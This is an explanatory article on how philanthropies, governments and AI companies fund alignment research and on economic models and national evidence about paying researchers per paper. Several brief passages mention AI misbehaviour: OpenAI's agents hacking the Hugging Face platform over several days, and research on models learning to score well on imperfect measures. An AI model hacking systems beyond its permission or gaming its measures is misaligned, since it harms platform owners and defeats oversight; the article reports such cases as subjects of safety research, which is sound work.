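# How to fund alignment research without rewarding volume over substance

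## What does alignment research produce, and who pays for it?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release of February 2026, without progress on alignment, increasingly powerful models could act in ways that are hard to anticipate or control. Philanthropies, governments and the AI companies themselves pay for the work, and all of them have to decide whose research to fund. Funders in older sciences have often decided by counting papers, citations or finished projects. Counting is easy and looks fair, but it can also change what researchers do.

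The problems in alignment research are fairly concrete. Two of them appear in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for proposals from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. When does training a model on one narrow harmful task make it misbehave in unrelated ones? And what early signs show that a model is learning to score well on an imperfect measure without doing the job it is meant to measure?

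The most familiar product of alignment research is the conference paper. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, researchers send much of their best work to conferences rather than journals, and volunteer reviewers decide what gets in. Many researchers also post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before reviewers have approved it. Thinking Machines Lab linked to the preprint for nearly all the earlier work it listed for applicants. Some ideas never become papers, and researchers instead argue them out in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two public discussion sites where the only review is other users' comments and votes.

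Researchers also make things for other researchers to use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. TamperBench, for example, tests how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone retrains it. Published code lets another team rerun an experiment or extend it. Mathematicians contribute proofs, and more of them may soon do so. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an initial $10 million for an institute that Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Programmes such as MATS train new researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors.

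Some valuable work would add little to a count of papers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the developer platform Hugging Face over several days in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab invited negative and impossibility results, which show what a safety method cannot achieve. A researcher who spends a year showing that an approach fails may publish one paper or none, while a colleague who runs the same test on each new model can publish five.

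### Output incentives and the behaviour they may encourage

An output-based incentive is any rule that ties money, jobs or renewal to a count or score of research products. For example, a university might pay its staff a bonus for each journal article, or a foundation might renew a grant only if the team has published three papers.

A rule like this gives researchers a reason to raise their paper count in ways that add no knowledge. They can split one study into several papers, which critics call salami-slicing. For example, a team might test one training method on three models and write three papers with much the same text. All three may be true, but reviewers and readers have to go through the same study three times. Researchers can also publish in a low-quality venue, meaning a journal or conference that checks submissions weakly or not at all, such as one that accepts any manuscript within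 days of receiving the fee. The paper then adds to the author's count even if nobody has checked it for mistakes.

Questionable research practices do more harm, because they make the results themselves less reliable, though they stop short of fraud. A researcher might test a safety technique on ten benchmarks, find that it helps on four, and report only those four. The published numbers are real, so an outsider has little chance of noticing the omission. Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, such as making up scores for a model that nobody ran.

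Whether paying for output causes any of this is an empirical question. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people benefit from raising it, is a reason to suspect that it might.

### Who rewards whom

An incentive for an institution need not reach the researchers who work there. Under performance-based research funding, for example, a state divides its research budget among universities by measured results. A university can pass that incentive on by promoting the researchers with the longest publication lists, or it can keep hiring by reading candidates' work.

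Much alignment research happens in nonprofits rather than universities. Funders pay the nonprofits, which pay their employees. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, more than double their support over the previous four years. A grant that large matters a great deal to Epoch AI's leaders, but whether a junior analyst there feels any pressure to publish depends on how those leaders run the organisation.

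The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in 2026, often paid individuals directly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, gives the fund's usual grant size as $5,000 to $200,000. An independent researcher who lives on such a grant loses next year's salary if the funder doesn't renew it, and has no employer to soften the loss.

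A funder can create an incentive to produce more output without intending to, and without using a formula, because applicants infer what wins grants from who won last time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists nearly ninety grantees with the amount and purpose of each grant, but the purpose is almost always "general support" and the list gives no reasons for the choices. Someone who wants to know what the winners had in common can look only at public material such as papers, posts and websites. If the winners tend to have long publication lists, applicants will conclude that long lists win grants, even if the evaluators ignored the lists and read the work.

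According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so anyone hoping to be approached also has a motive to be visible. Publishing the reasons for grants should reduce the guesswork about what funders want. The new Transformative AI Fund plans to release quarterly reports with representative write-ups of what it funded and why, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Applicants will still copy what they see there, but at least they will be copying the evaluators' actual reasoning.

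### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna created it and have supplied most of its money. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other ways of bringing people in) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

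How much of this pays for alignment research depends heavily on how one defines it. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which is less than half of the broader figure. Transformer, a news outlet that Coefficient Giving funds, used a stricter definition in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). It classed only about $12 million of the philanthropy's 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight, about a fourteenth of the $168 million. Any headline figure for "AI safety funding" may therefore overstate the money for alignment research several times over. Funding for alignment research in the narrow sense is now growing too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will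 do alignment research.

The other private funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about two-thirds of that came in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million this year, some of it to other causes. These totals partly overlap, since funders give to one another's programmes.

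The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025 and expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns about $29 million of the 2025 total to AI, and here too that category is broad. The largest 2025 recommendation, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts, and $1.6 million went to the AI Policy Institute. MATS received $289,000, and the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's research programme received $593,000.

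The Long-Term Future Fund reached an unusual number of people for its size, making more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its managers said they were closing it because other funders had since set up large programmes for the same kind of work and they had other valuable uses for their time. About three-quarters of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform whose first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which opened with roughly $1 million.

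Governments pay less. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of public agencies, companies and charities. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year, but it expects to offer other academic grants. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into a separate programme, Safeguarded AI.

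AI companies fund outside alignment research and also employ alignment researchers of their own. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support. Leading developers and philanthropies together put over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Thinking Machines Lab offers computing credits worth up to $50,000 per project. None of these grant totals includes the salaries of the companies' own researchers or the computing power they use.

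Alignment research depends heavily on one organisation, Coefficient Giving, and behind it on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, with over $200 million of it from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Roughly four dollars in five therefore came from Good Ventures. Alignment researchers have few other funders of similar size to apply to, so whatever they believe Coefficient Giving rewards, rightly or wrongly, can shape the work of the whole field.

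### The money on its way

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traced the charitable money that could follow. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more in shares. The seven founders have separately said that they will give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at the listing price, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

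Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait up to a year, and Anthropic has not said when its fund will start paying out. The totals also depend on the share price. The combined estimate for the company fund, employee pledges and matches fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days of the listing. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly rises and falls with the value of those same companies.

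Most of the money will not go to AI safety, let alone alignment. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are preparing to ask for it too. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). His figure assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public and that donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) proposes narrowing such totals step by step, based on how much donors can sell, how quickly they pay out and which causes they choose. Even a small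 share would be large for this field, though. One per cent of $37 billion is $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's total commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were making AI safety grants in March 2026. If they had to place $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million a year. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. It has shortened its investigations, and it approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

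Under these conditions, funders are tempted to rely on countable signals, because checking a proof or rerunning an experiment can take an expert days, while anyone can look over a list of publications in a few minutes. The temptation is probably strongest for new donors. Anthropic's employees know AI better than most philanthropists know the causes they support, but they have jobs to do. Researchers with many papers are easy to find, and according to the announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, individuals without good contacts tend to fund whatever is easiest to find.

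Funders can move faster without relying on counts. Coefficient Giving sped up partly by moving decisions closer to the grantmakers who know each case best, which relies more on personal judgement. Funders also disagree about what is scarce. The team behind the Transformative AI Fund thinks the field lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. The outgoing Long-Term Future Fund lead doubts that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck and would rather improve the community's ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked. If either is right, hiring more grantmakers will only partly relieve the pressure, and a funder in a hurry may start counting something other than papers, such as new organisations, staff hired or dollars spent. Coefficient Giving is alert to the risk of counting dollars. It calls its spending totals a proxy for the good opportunities it finds,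 and says it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

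## Why would paying for output lower its quality?

Economists and people who study science have described three ways that paying by the paper can lower the quality of research. Researchers may shift their time away from work that earns them nothing, such as checking results. Careless methods may spread because careless groups publish more and train more successors, even if nobody is responding to the money. And the number of papers may gradually stop being a reliable sign of good research.

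### Time moves to the work that pays

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and their staff would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that this is because most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part takes time from the rest. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not cover.

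The same model fits a researcher who divides their time between writing papers and checking them, for example by rerunning an experiment or hunting for bugs in the code. The funder can count the papers but cannot see the checking. It pays a fixed sum plus β times the measured output, so β is the rate for each unit of output. (Holmstrom and Milgrom call this rate α.)

Each extra hour of work is harder on the researcher than the last, because they are more tired and have less free time left. They therefore keep writing until the pay for another hour no longer makes up for the strain. Checking earns nothing, so they check only for as long as they are happy to do it unpaid. They may still do some, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point. But writing and checking draw on the same energy, so when the pay rate β goes up, the researcher writes more and stops checking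 sooner.

A higher β also makes the researcher's income less certain, since the number of papers that reviewers accept depends partly on luck. Most people dislike that uncertainty, and the funder has to pay them more to put up with it. The best β is the one that maximises the value of the research to the funder, minus what the effort and the uncertainty cost the researcher. The fixed sum only settles how the two sides share the gain. If the researcher does some of both tasks, the best rate is:

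β = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the funder of one more hour of writing and one more hour of checking. C₁₂ is how much an hour of writing adds to the cost of checking, and C₂₂ is how much an hour of checking adds to the cost of the next one. Their ratio, C₁₂/C₂₂, is the amount of checking the researcher gives up for each extra hour of writing. The numerator is therefore what the funder gains from an extra hour of writing minus what it loses in checking. In the denominator, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure, r is the researcher's dislike of risk, and the last bracket is how fast the cost of writing rises once the researcher has cut back on checking.

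Suppose an hour of writing is worth $100 to the funder and an hour of checking is worth $150. If each extra hour of writing takes half an hour away from checking, the funder gains $100 − $75 = $25. If luck doesn't affect the measure of output, the funder should pay $25 for an hour's worth of papers, a quarter of what the writing is worth. If the researcher gives up 40 minutes of checking instead, the loss is $100 and the best rate is zero. If they give up more than that, the best rate is negative, which means charging the researcher for every paper. The researcher could avoid the charge by not releasing finished papers, so in practice the funder should just pay a salary.

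Luck and researchers' dislike of risk can lower the best rate of pay per paper, but only the checking that researchers give up can reduce it to zero. Counting papers more accurately does not prevent that loss.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a case in which the worker minds only how many hours they work, not how they divide them between tasks. Even a tiny β then leads the researcher to spend all their time writing and none checking. If unchecked research is worthless to the funder, the best rate is zero, even for a researcher who does not mind risk. On a fixed salary, the same researcher works for as long as they enjoy it and will divide the hours however the funder asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are a great nuisance. A builder in a hurry may take less care over details that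 nobody can measure.

The case for a salary depends on the researcher's willingness to do some checking unpaid. If they would never check anything, paying for papers can't reduce their checking. Writing and checking may also help each other. A researcher who has to write up a result may notice a gap in the evidence that they would otherwise have missed, and the best rate per paper is then higher than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

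Evidence from other jobs mostly fits the model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) describes a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised output and lowered quality. In another experiment, teachers who could earn money for their pupils' test scores spent more time on test preparation, but there was little sign that they taught the subject more or better. Quality is probably easier to inspect in a factory than in research, so the problem may well be worse for research funders.

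A flat salary does not remove the incentive to publish more if future employers or funders count papers. In Holmstrom's theory of career concerns, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes, employers cannot see ability directly, so they infer it from past results and offer more to people who have done well. Someone on a flat wage therefore works hard to impress the next employer, sometimes harder than the work is worth. A foundation that pays flat salaries but mostly renews the grants of people with long publication lists is still paying for the number of papers, with a delay. If it ignores the lists, a salary has the further advantage that researchers keep their income when a project fails.

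Funders can also follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another. For example, a funder might pay one team for each model it runs through a standard benchmark, and employ a second team on salary to look for mistakes in the benchmark.

### Careless methods can spread without cheating

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, researchers notice the money and respond to it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argued in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that quality can fall even if no researcher responds to the money. They compared research methods to giraffes' necks, which grew longer over the generations because long-necked giraffes got more food and had more offspring, not because any giraffe stretched. In the same way, a laboratory whose habits produce many papers places more of its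 students in good jobs, and the students take those habits with them.

To test this logic, they simulated 100 laboratories. In each round, a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If the result is positive, the laboratory publishes it and scores a point, whether or not the result is correct. Laboratories never publish negative results. At the end of the round, the computer picks some laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another random group, and the highest scorer in that group founds a new laboratory, which copies its parent's methods with a 1% chance of a small random change. No laboratory cheats or changes its own methods.

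Each laboratory has an effort level from 1 to 100. More effort makes mistakes rarer but slows the work down. A laboratory with effort e starts a study in a given round with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. It detects 80% of true effects, and it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e). Every laboratory starts with an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%, the conventional limit in many sciences.

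Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each, and effort collapsed. Their formulas show why. A laboratory at the starting level of effort publishes in about 8% of rounds, and 36% of its papers are wrong, because false hypotheses are much more common than true ones. A laboratory with the lowest possible effort publishes in 68% of rounds, and 88% of its papers are wrong. It also makes more true discoveries, 8 per hundred rounds against 5. This is because in this model it still detects 80% of true effects, but a reader has to pick those 8 out from among 60 false ones.

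In a simulation by Smaldino and McElreath, effort fell even when laboratories repeated one another's studies. They made the conditions for this as favourable as they could. Journals accepted every repeat, each repeat earned half a point, and a laboratory lost 100 points whenever somebody failed to reproduce its finding. Forcing half of all studies to be repeats slowed the decline, but effort ended up just as low. To find out why, they compared careful and careless laboratories whose methods could not change. With enough repeats, the careful ones did better on average, but the highest scores went to a few careless ones that were lucky enough to avoid a failed repeat. In the full simulation, top scorers like these start the new laboratories.

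Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a coding error in the original that had kept laboratories from acting on their inclination to repeat studies. With the error corrected, repeats became very common for a while, making up nearly all studies after about 730,000 rounds, because journals accepted every one. But the repeats were careless too, and once effort had fallen far enough, new findings again brought greater rewards. A funder who rewards replications by number may get careless ones.

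It is harder to say how much of this happens in real laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, covering papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and the figure did not improve, although methodologists had been warning about low power since 1962. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would the expense of large studies. The simulated laboratories also get credit only for papers, and they cannot improve their odds by choosing hypotheses more carefully. Smaldino and McElreath point out that many hiring and grant committees try to judge quality, which may be enough to keep standards up in some fields.

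*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models a researcher who cares only about getting ahead. The researcher has resources for 2,000 observations, and setting up each study uses as much as 20 observations would. They choose how to divide these resources between looking for new effects and confirming old ones, and how large to make each study. In the model, journals publish exploratory studies only if the result is statistically significant, and new findings earn extra credit. The best plan for the researcher's career is to run many small exploratory studies, each with only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect. About half of the published papers are then wrong. If false positives earned no credit, the best sample size would be four times as large.

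Some funders hope to discourage researchers from publishing for volume by judging them only on their few best papers, as the UK's national research assessment did at the time, with four per person. In Higginson and Munafò's model, this makes things worse, because when only a few papers count and novelty counts most, researchers put nearly all their effort into small exploratory studies. They recommend counting more of each researcher's output and giving less weight to striking results, so that researchers benefit from confirming earlier findings. This seems to conflict with Smaldino and McElreath's advice to resist counting papers, but the damage in both models comes from rewarding positive results whether or not they are true, and a funder could stop doing that while looking at many papers or few.

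According to the review *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability*, it remains unclear how much strategies like these affect what real researchers do, consciously or not.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, that rewarding a measure makes it less reliable, goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants, and a funder has to deal with each differently.

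The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without anyone behaving badly. A paper count reflects both skill and luck, such as an easy topic or a generous reviewer. The ten people with the most papers are likely to have been luckier than most, so a funder who picks them should expect them to do somewhat less well next time. Policing will not help with this, but a second, independent piece of evidence will help the funder distinguish skill from luck.

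In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the normal range fails at extreme values. Someone with three papers a year has probably done more research than someone with none, but someone with forty has probably put their name to other people's work or published things that took very little time. A funder can deal with this by ignoring papers beyond a sensible number.

The causal variant arises when a funder pushes up a measure and expects the quality it stands for to improve as a result. Good researchers may have many citations because other people find their work useful, but a researcher who gets more citations by, say, choosing a more popular topic doesn't necessarily become more useful.

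In the adversarial variant, people study the measure to beat it. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who wanted to show how easy this is. They wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own work extensively in them, and posted them on a university server. Google Scholar indexed the papers, and the researchers' h-index scores rose sharply. (A scientist has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.) A secret or changing measure is harder to beat, but also harder for applicants to understand.

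Some adaptations do harm that an audit of the published papers would not detect, because every paper is still correct. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) lists researchers who move to more fashionable fields, senior scientists who are reluctant to work with juniors because juniors often publish in less prestigious journals, and institutions that prefer people with long publication records to talented younger ones.

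### Ten checked papers or twenty unchecked ones

To see how heavily a funder would have to penalize errors for careful work to earn more than rushed work, suppose a researcher has 2,000 hours, about a year's work. They can write 10 papers and check them, in which case 5% are wrong, or write 20 without checking, in which case 30% are wrong.

| | 10 checked papers | 20 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
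| Hours per paper | 200 | 100 |
| Correct papers, on average | 9.5 | 14 |
| Wrong papers, on average | 0.5 | 6 |
| Score at one point per paper | 10 | 20 |
| Average score with a 10% audit and an 18-point penalty | 9.1 | 9.2 |

A funder who pays per paper pays twice as much for the unchecked work. That work also includes more correct papers, 14 against 9.5, so it would be the better choice if wrong papers did no harm. But the 4.5 extra correct papers come with 5.5 extra wrong ones, so checking is worthwhile if a wrong paper does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A mistake that other teams build on for a year could easily do more harm than that.

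Now suppose the funder audits a share a of all papers, finds every error in them, and deducts k points for each. The careful researcher can expect 10 − 0.5ak points and the careless one 20 − 6ak. The two strategies tie when 5.5ak = 10, which makes ak about 1.8. A funder who audits 10% of papers therefore needs a penalty of about 18 points per error, nearly two years of a careful researcher's output, and about one careful researcher in twenty would lose that much in any given year. If the auditors miss half of the errors, the penalty has to be about 36 points.

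Even then, average scores don't show the problem that Smaldino and McElreath found. Under a 10% audit, a careless researcher has a 54% chance of getting through the year without a detected error and keeping all 20 points. Suppose the funder supports 100 careful and 100 careless researchers and renews the 50 with the highest scores. About 54 careless researchers will have 20 points and no careful one can have more than 10, so every renewal will go to a careless researcher. A larger penalty would not change this, because it applies only to researchers with detected errors. The funder would have to audit far more papers or stop renewing by rank. If it audited half of all papers, only about 4 of the 100 careless researchers would have no detected errors.

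In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation and got a more hopeful result. Each audit examined the whole record of one laboratory with at least 50 papers. Without audits, research quality collapsed in all but 0.2% of runs. Auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the collapse in 71% of runs, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. They estimated that audits at the higher rate would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

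Most of this benefit depends on the assumption that an audit makes a laboratory more careful, along with the laboratories that trained it or that it trained. When Barnett and colleagues removed the assumption, the audits achieved almost nothing. The audits also failed when laboratories had low standards to begin with, which Barnett and colleagues think may be the situation today. In the main version, auditors closed about one in three audited laboratories, but the audits worked better when auditors closed none. If real researchers take more care after an audit, a funder may not need penalties anywhere near 18 points. Barnett and colleagues suggest testing this with a trial on five to ten laboratories.

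### When paying for output should work

Output pay is safest when the funder can easily see the quality of what it buys. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely. The evidence the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites that people respond to incentives includes two studies of jobs where quality is fairly easy to check. When a company that installs car windscreens switched from fixed wages to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from existing workers doing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. Tree planters became over 20% more productive after a similar change. A supervisor can count the trees and check that they are planted properly.

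Some research products, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, so a funder who pays for such proofs does not risk buying wrong ones, though it may still buy trivial ones. A claim that a training method makes models safer is much harder to check, so a funder who pays for such claims by the paper risks buying wrong ones as well as trivial ones.

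Paying for papers should also help where people produce very few of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that each additional unit of work is worth a little less to the funder, so an hour of writing is worth most where people write almost nothing. B₁ in their formula is then large, and the best rate is probably above zero even if some checking is lost. A university department whose staff have published nothing for years has much to gain from a bonus for papers and little careful work to lose. By the same reasoning, the funder should lower the bonus as output grows, because another paper is then worth less and the checking it displaces is worth more. This is a deduction from the model, but governments and universities that began paying by the paper have since provided a rough test of it.

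## What happened when governments and universities paid by the paper?

Researchers usually publish more when funding is tied to their papers. Whether their research gets worse is far less certain. Much of the debate is about Australia, where two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same kind of data.

### Australia paid the same for every paper

In the 1990s the Australian government funded university research through project grants, which two research councils awarded after expert review, and through general grants to universities. It earmarked about 5% of the general grants for research and divided that share among the universities by formula. At first the formula was based only on the money a university had raised from outside. In 1995 the government added publications and research students. Publications determined 12.5% of the funding in the largest scheme, the Research Quantum,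 in 1996 and 10% in 2000.

Australian universities soon worked out how much a paper earned them, which Linda Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, put at A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000. By 2002 the government had moved much more money into its formulas, and a journal article earned A$3,307 and a book about five times as much. Journals had to use peer review, but a paper in *Nature* earned the same as one in a journal that few people read. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, as Butler noted in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*.

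Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) found that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journal articles, had risen by 25% in a decade. Meanwhile, its citation ranking among 11 rich countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening.

To find out where the extra papers were being published, Butler sorted the journals in the index into four groups by how often their papers were cited. She then compared the Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group before and after the government began collecting publication lists in 1993.

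| Journals | Change, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Universities published more in journals of every kind, but output grew fastest in the least-cited ones. Suppose a university starts with 25 papers in each of four groups of journals, ranked by citations, and grows at the later rates. It ends up with about 150 papers, including 50 in the least-cited group. Its papers in the most-cited group rise from 25 to 32, but their share of its output falls from 25% to 21%.

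Butler ruled out several other explanations. Reforms in 1988 had turned many colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers. Staff numbers grew no faster than before. Australia's national science agency, hospitals and government research agencies received no money through this formula, and Butler found no turning point in their output at the time. Output grew most in the least-cited journals in every scientific field except medicine, where it grew about equally in the two lower groups of journals.

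These comparisons make it likely that something specific to universities raised their output in the 1990s, but they do not prove that it was the formula. A thousand dollars covers only a small part of the cost of producing a paper, and Central Queensland University complained that collecting and verifying its publications cost more than they earned. The formula may have worked mainly as a signal that universities passed on through budgets and promotions. Butler herself blamed an "increased culture of evaluation", which is broader than any one formula. According to Butler's dates, Australia had also already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. The formula cannot have caused that part of the fall, though it may have made recovery harder.

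By 1999 the government suspected that it was buying volume at the expense of quality, and it proposed to stop counting publications. The universities' own association objected. More than half of the universities earned over 10% of their Research Quantum money from publications, and one earned over 40%, so many stood to lose. The government kept the count. According to O'Neill (2002), in *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, Butler also warned that removing it without careful thought could cause problems just as bad.

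### The case against Butler

Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with a longer run of years and rejected her conclusion. They found that both Australia's share of the world's papers and the quality of its research had risen, and they saw little sign of a decline even when they reconstructed Butler's own data. They concluded that output funding, if it affects quality at all, improves it.

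Part of the disagreement may come from how Butler measured impact. Gareev and Peker (2023) explain in *Quantity versus Quality in Publication Activity* that she divided a country's share of the world's citations by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2% of the papers and 1.8% of the citations scores 0.9. Because the score is relative, if citations per paper rise by 5% in Australia and by 15% elsewhere, Australia's score falls even though its papers are cited more than before. The choice of period may also matter, because Butler's series ended in 2000. If impact dipped in the 1990s and then recovered, both sides could be right about the years they studied. But that would not explain why van den Besselaar and colleagues could hardly find the dip in her data.

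Butler, Jochen Gläser, Ben Martin, and Kaare Aagaard with Jesper Schneider published replies. In *When social scientists disagree* (2017), Martin compared the two claims and asked how such a disagreement could arise. According to Gareev and Peker, he tried to reconcile the two sides and thought the 2017 team had somewhat overstated Butler's claim. She had never denied that Australia was publishing more in the best journals.

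Neither side can show what Australian researchers would have done without the formula, because it applied to every university at once. Butler can at least compare universities with other research sectors, but those sectors were not much like universities even before 1993. Hospitals, for example, had been publishing a growing share of the papers in top journals for 20 years. Adding more years does not solve this problem and brings in the effects of other policies. In 2001 the government nearly trebled the money it distributed by formula and tied a large part of it to students finishing research degrees, so an improvement after that date could have many causes. Gläser and Grit Laudel have written about the difficulty of tracing national results to national policies, as the review *Science of science* (2022) notes.

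A better test would compare universities that passed the money down to individual researchers with those that did not. Butler made a start by comparing two universities with different approaches to managing research, but two are too few to settle the question. There is fairly good evidence that Australian universities published more and that their output grew fastest in little-cited journals. The evidence that Australian research got worse, or that the formula improved it, is weak.

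### Norway and Spain paid more for better journals

Since 1989, Spain has paid researchers a salary bonus for articles in prestigious journals, roughly the top third of each field. Butler cites a study by Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues which found that Spanish output in indexed journals then rose well above its long-term trend. The bonus achieved the government's goal of more papers and more international ones, but the rise in output doesn't show whether the papers were also better.

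Schneider's *Publications or Citations* describes how the designers of Norway's scheme knew about the Australian results and tried to avoid repeating them. They sorted journals and book publishers into two levels. Level 1 covers every outlet that meets basic scholarly standards, such as outside peer review. Level 2 is for the leading outlets in each field, which may account for no more than about a fifth of the field's publications. An article earns one point at level 1 and three at level 2, divided equally among its authors. From 2006 the government paid universities according to their points.

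Under this weighting, a researcher with time to write either one level 2 article or two level 1 articles would earn three points for the single article and two for the pair. Under the Australian formula, the two articles would have earned twice as much as the one. But a researcher who splits one level 1 study into two level 1 articles still doubles the reward.

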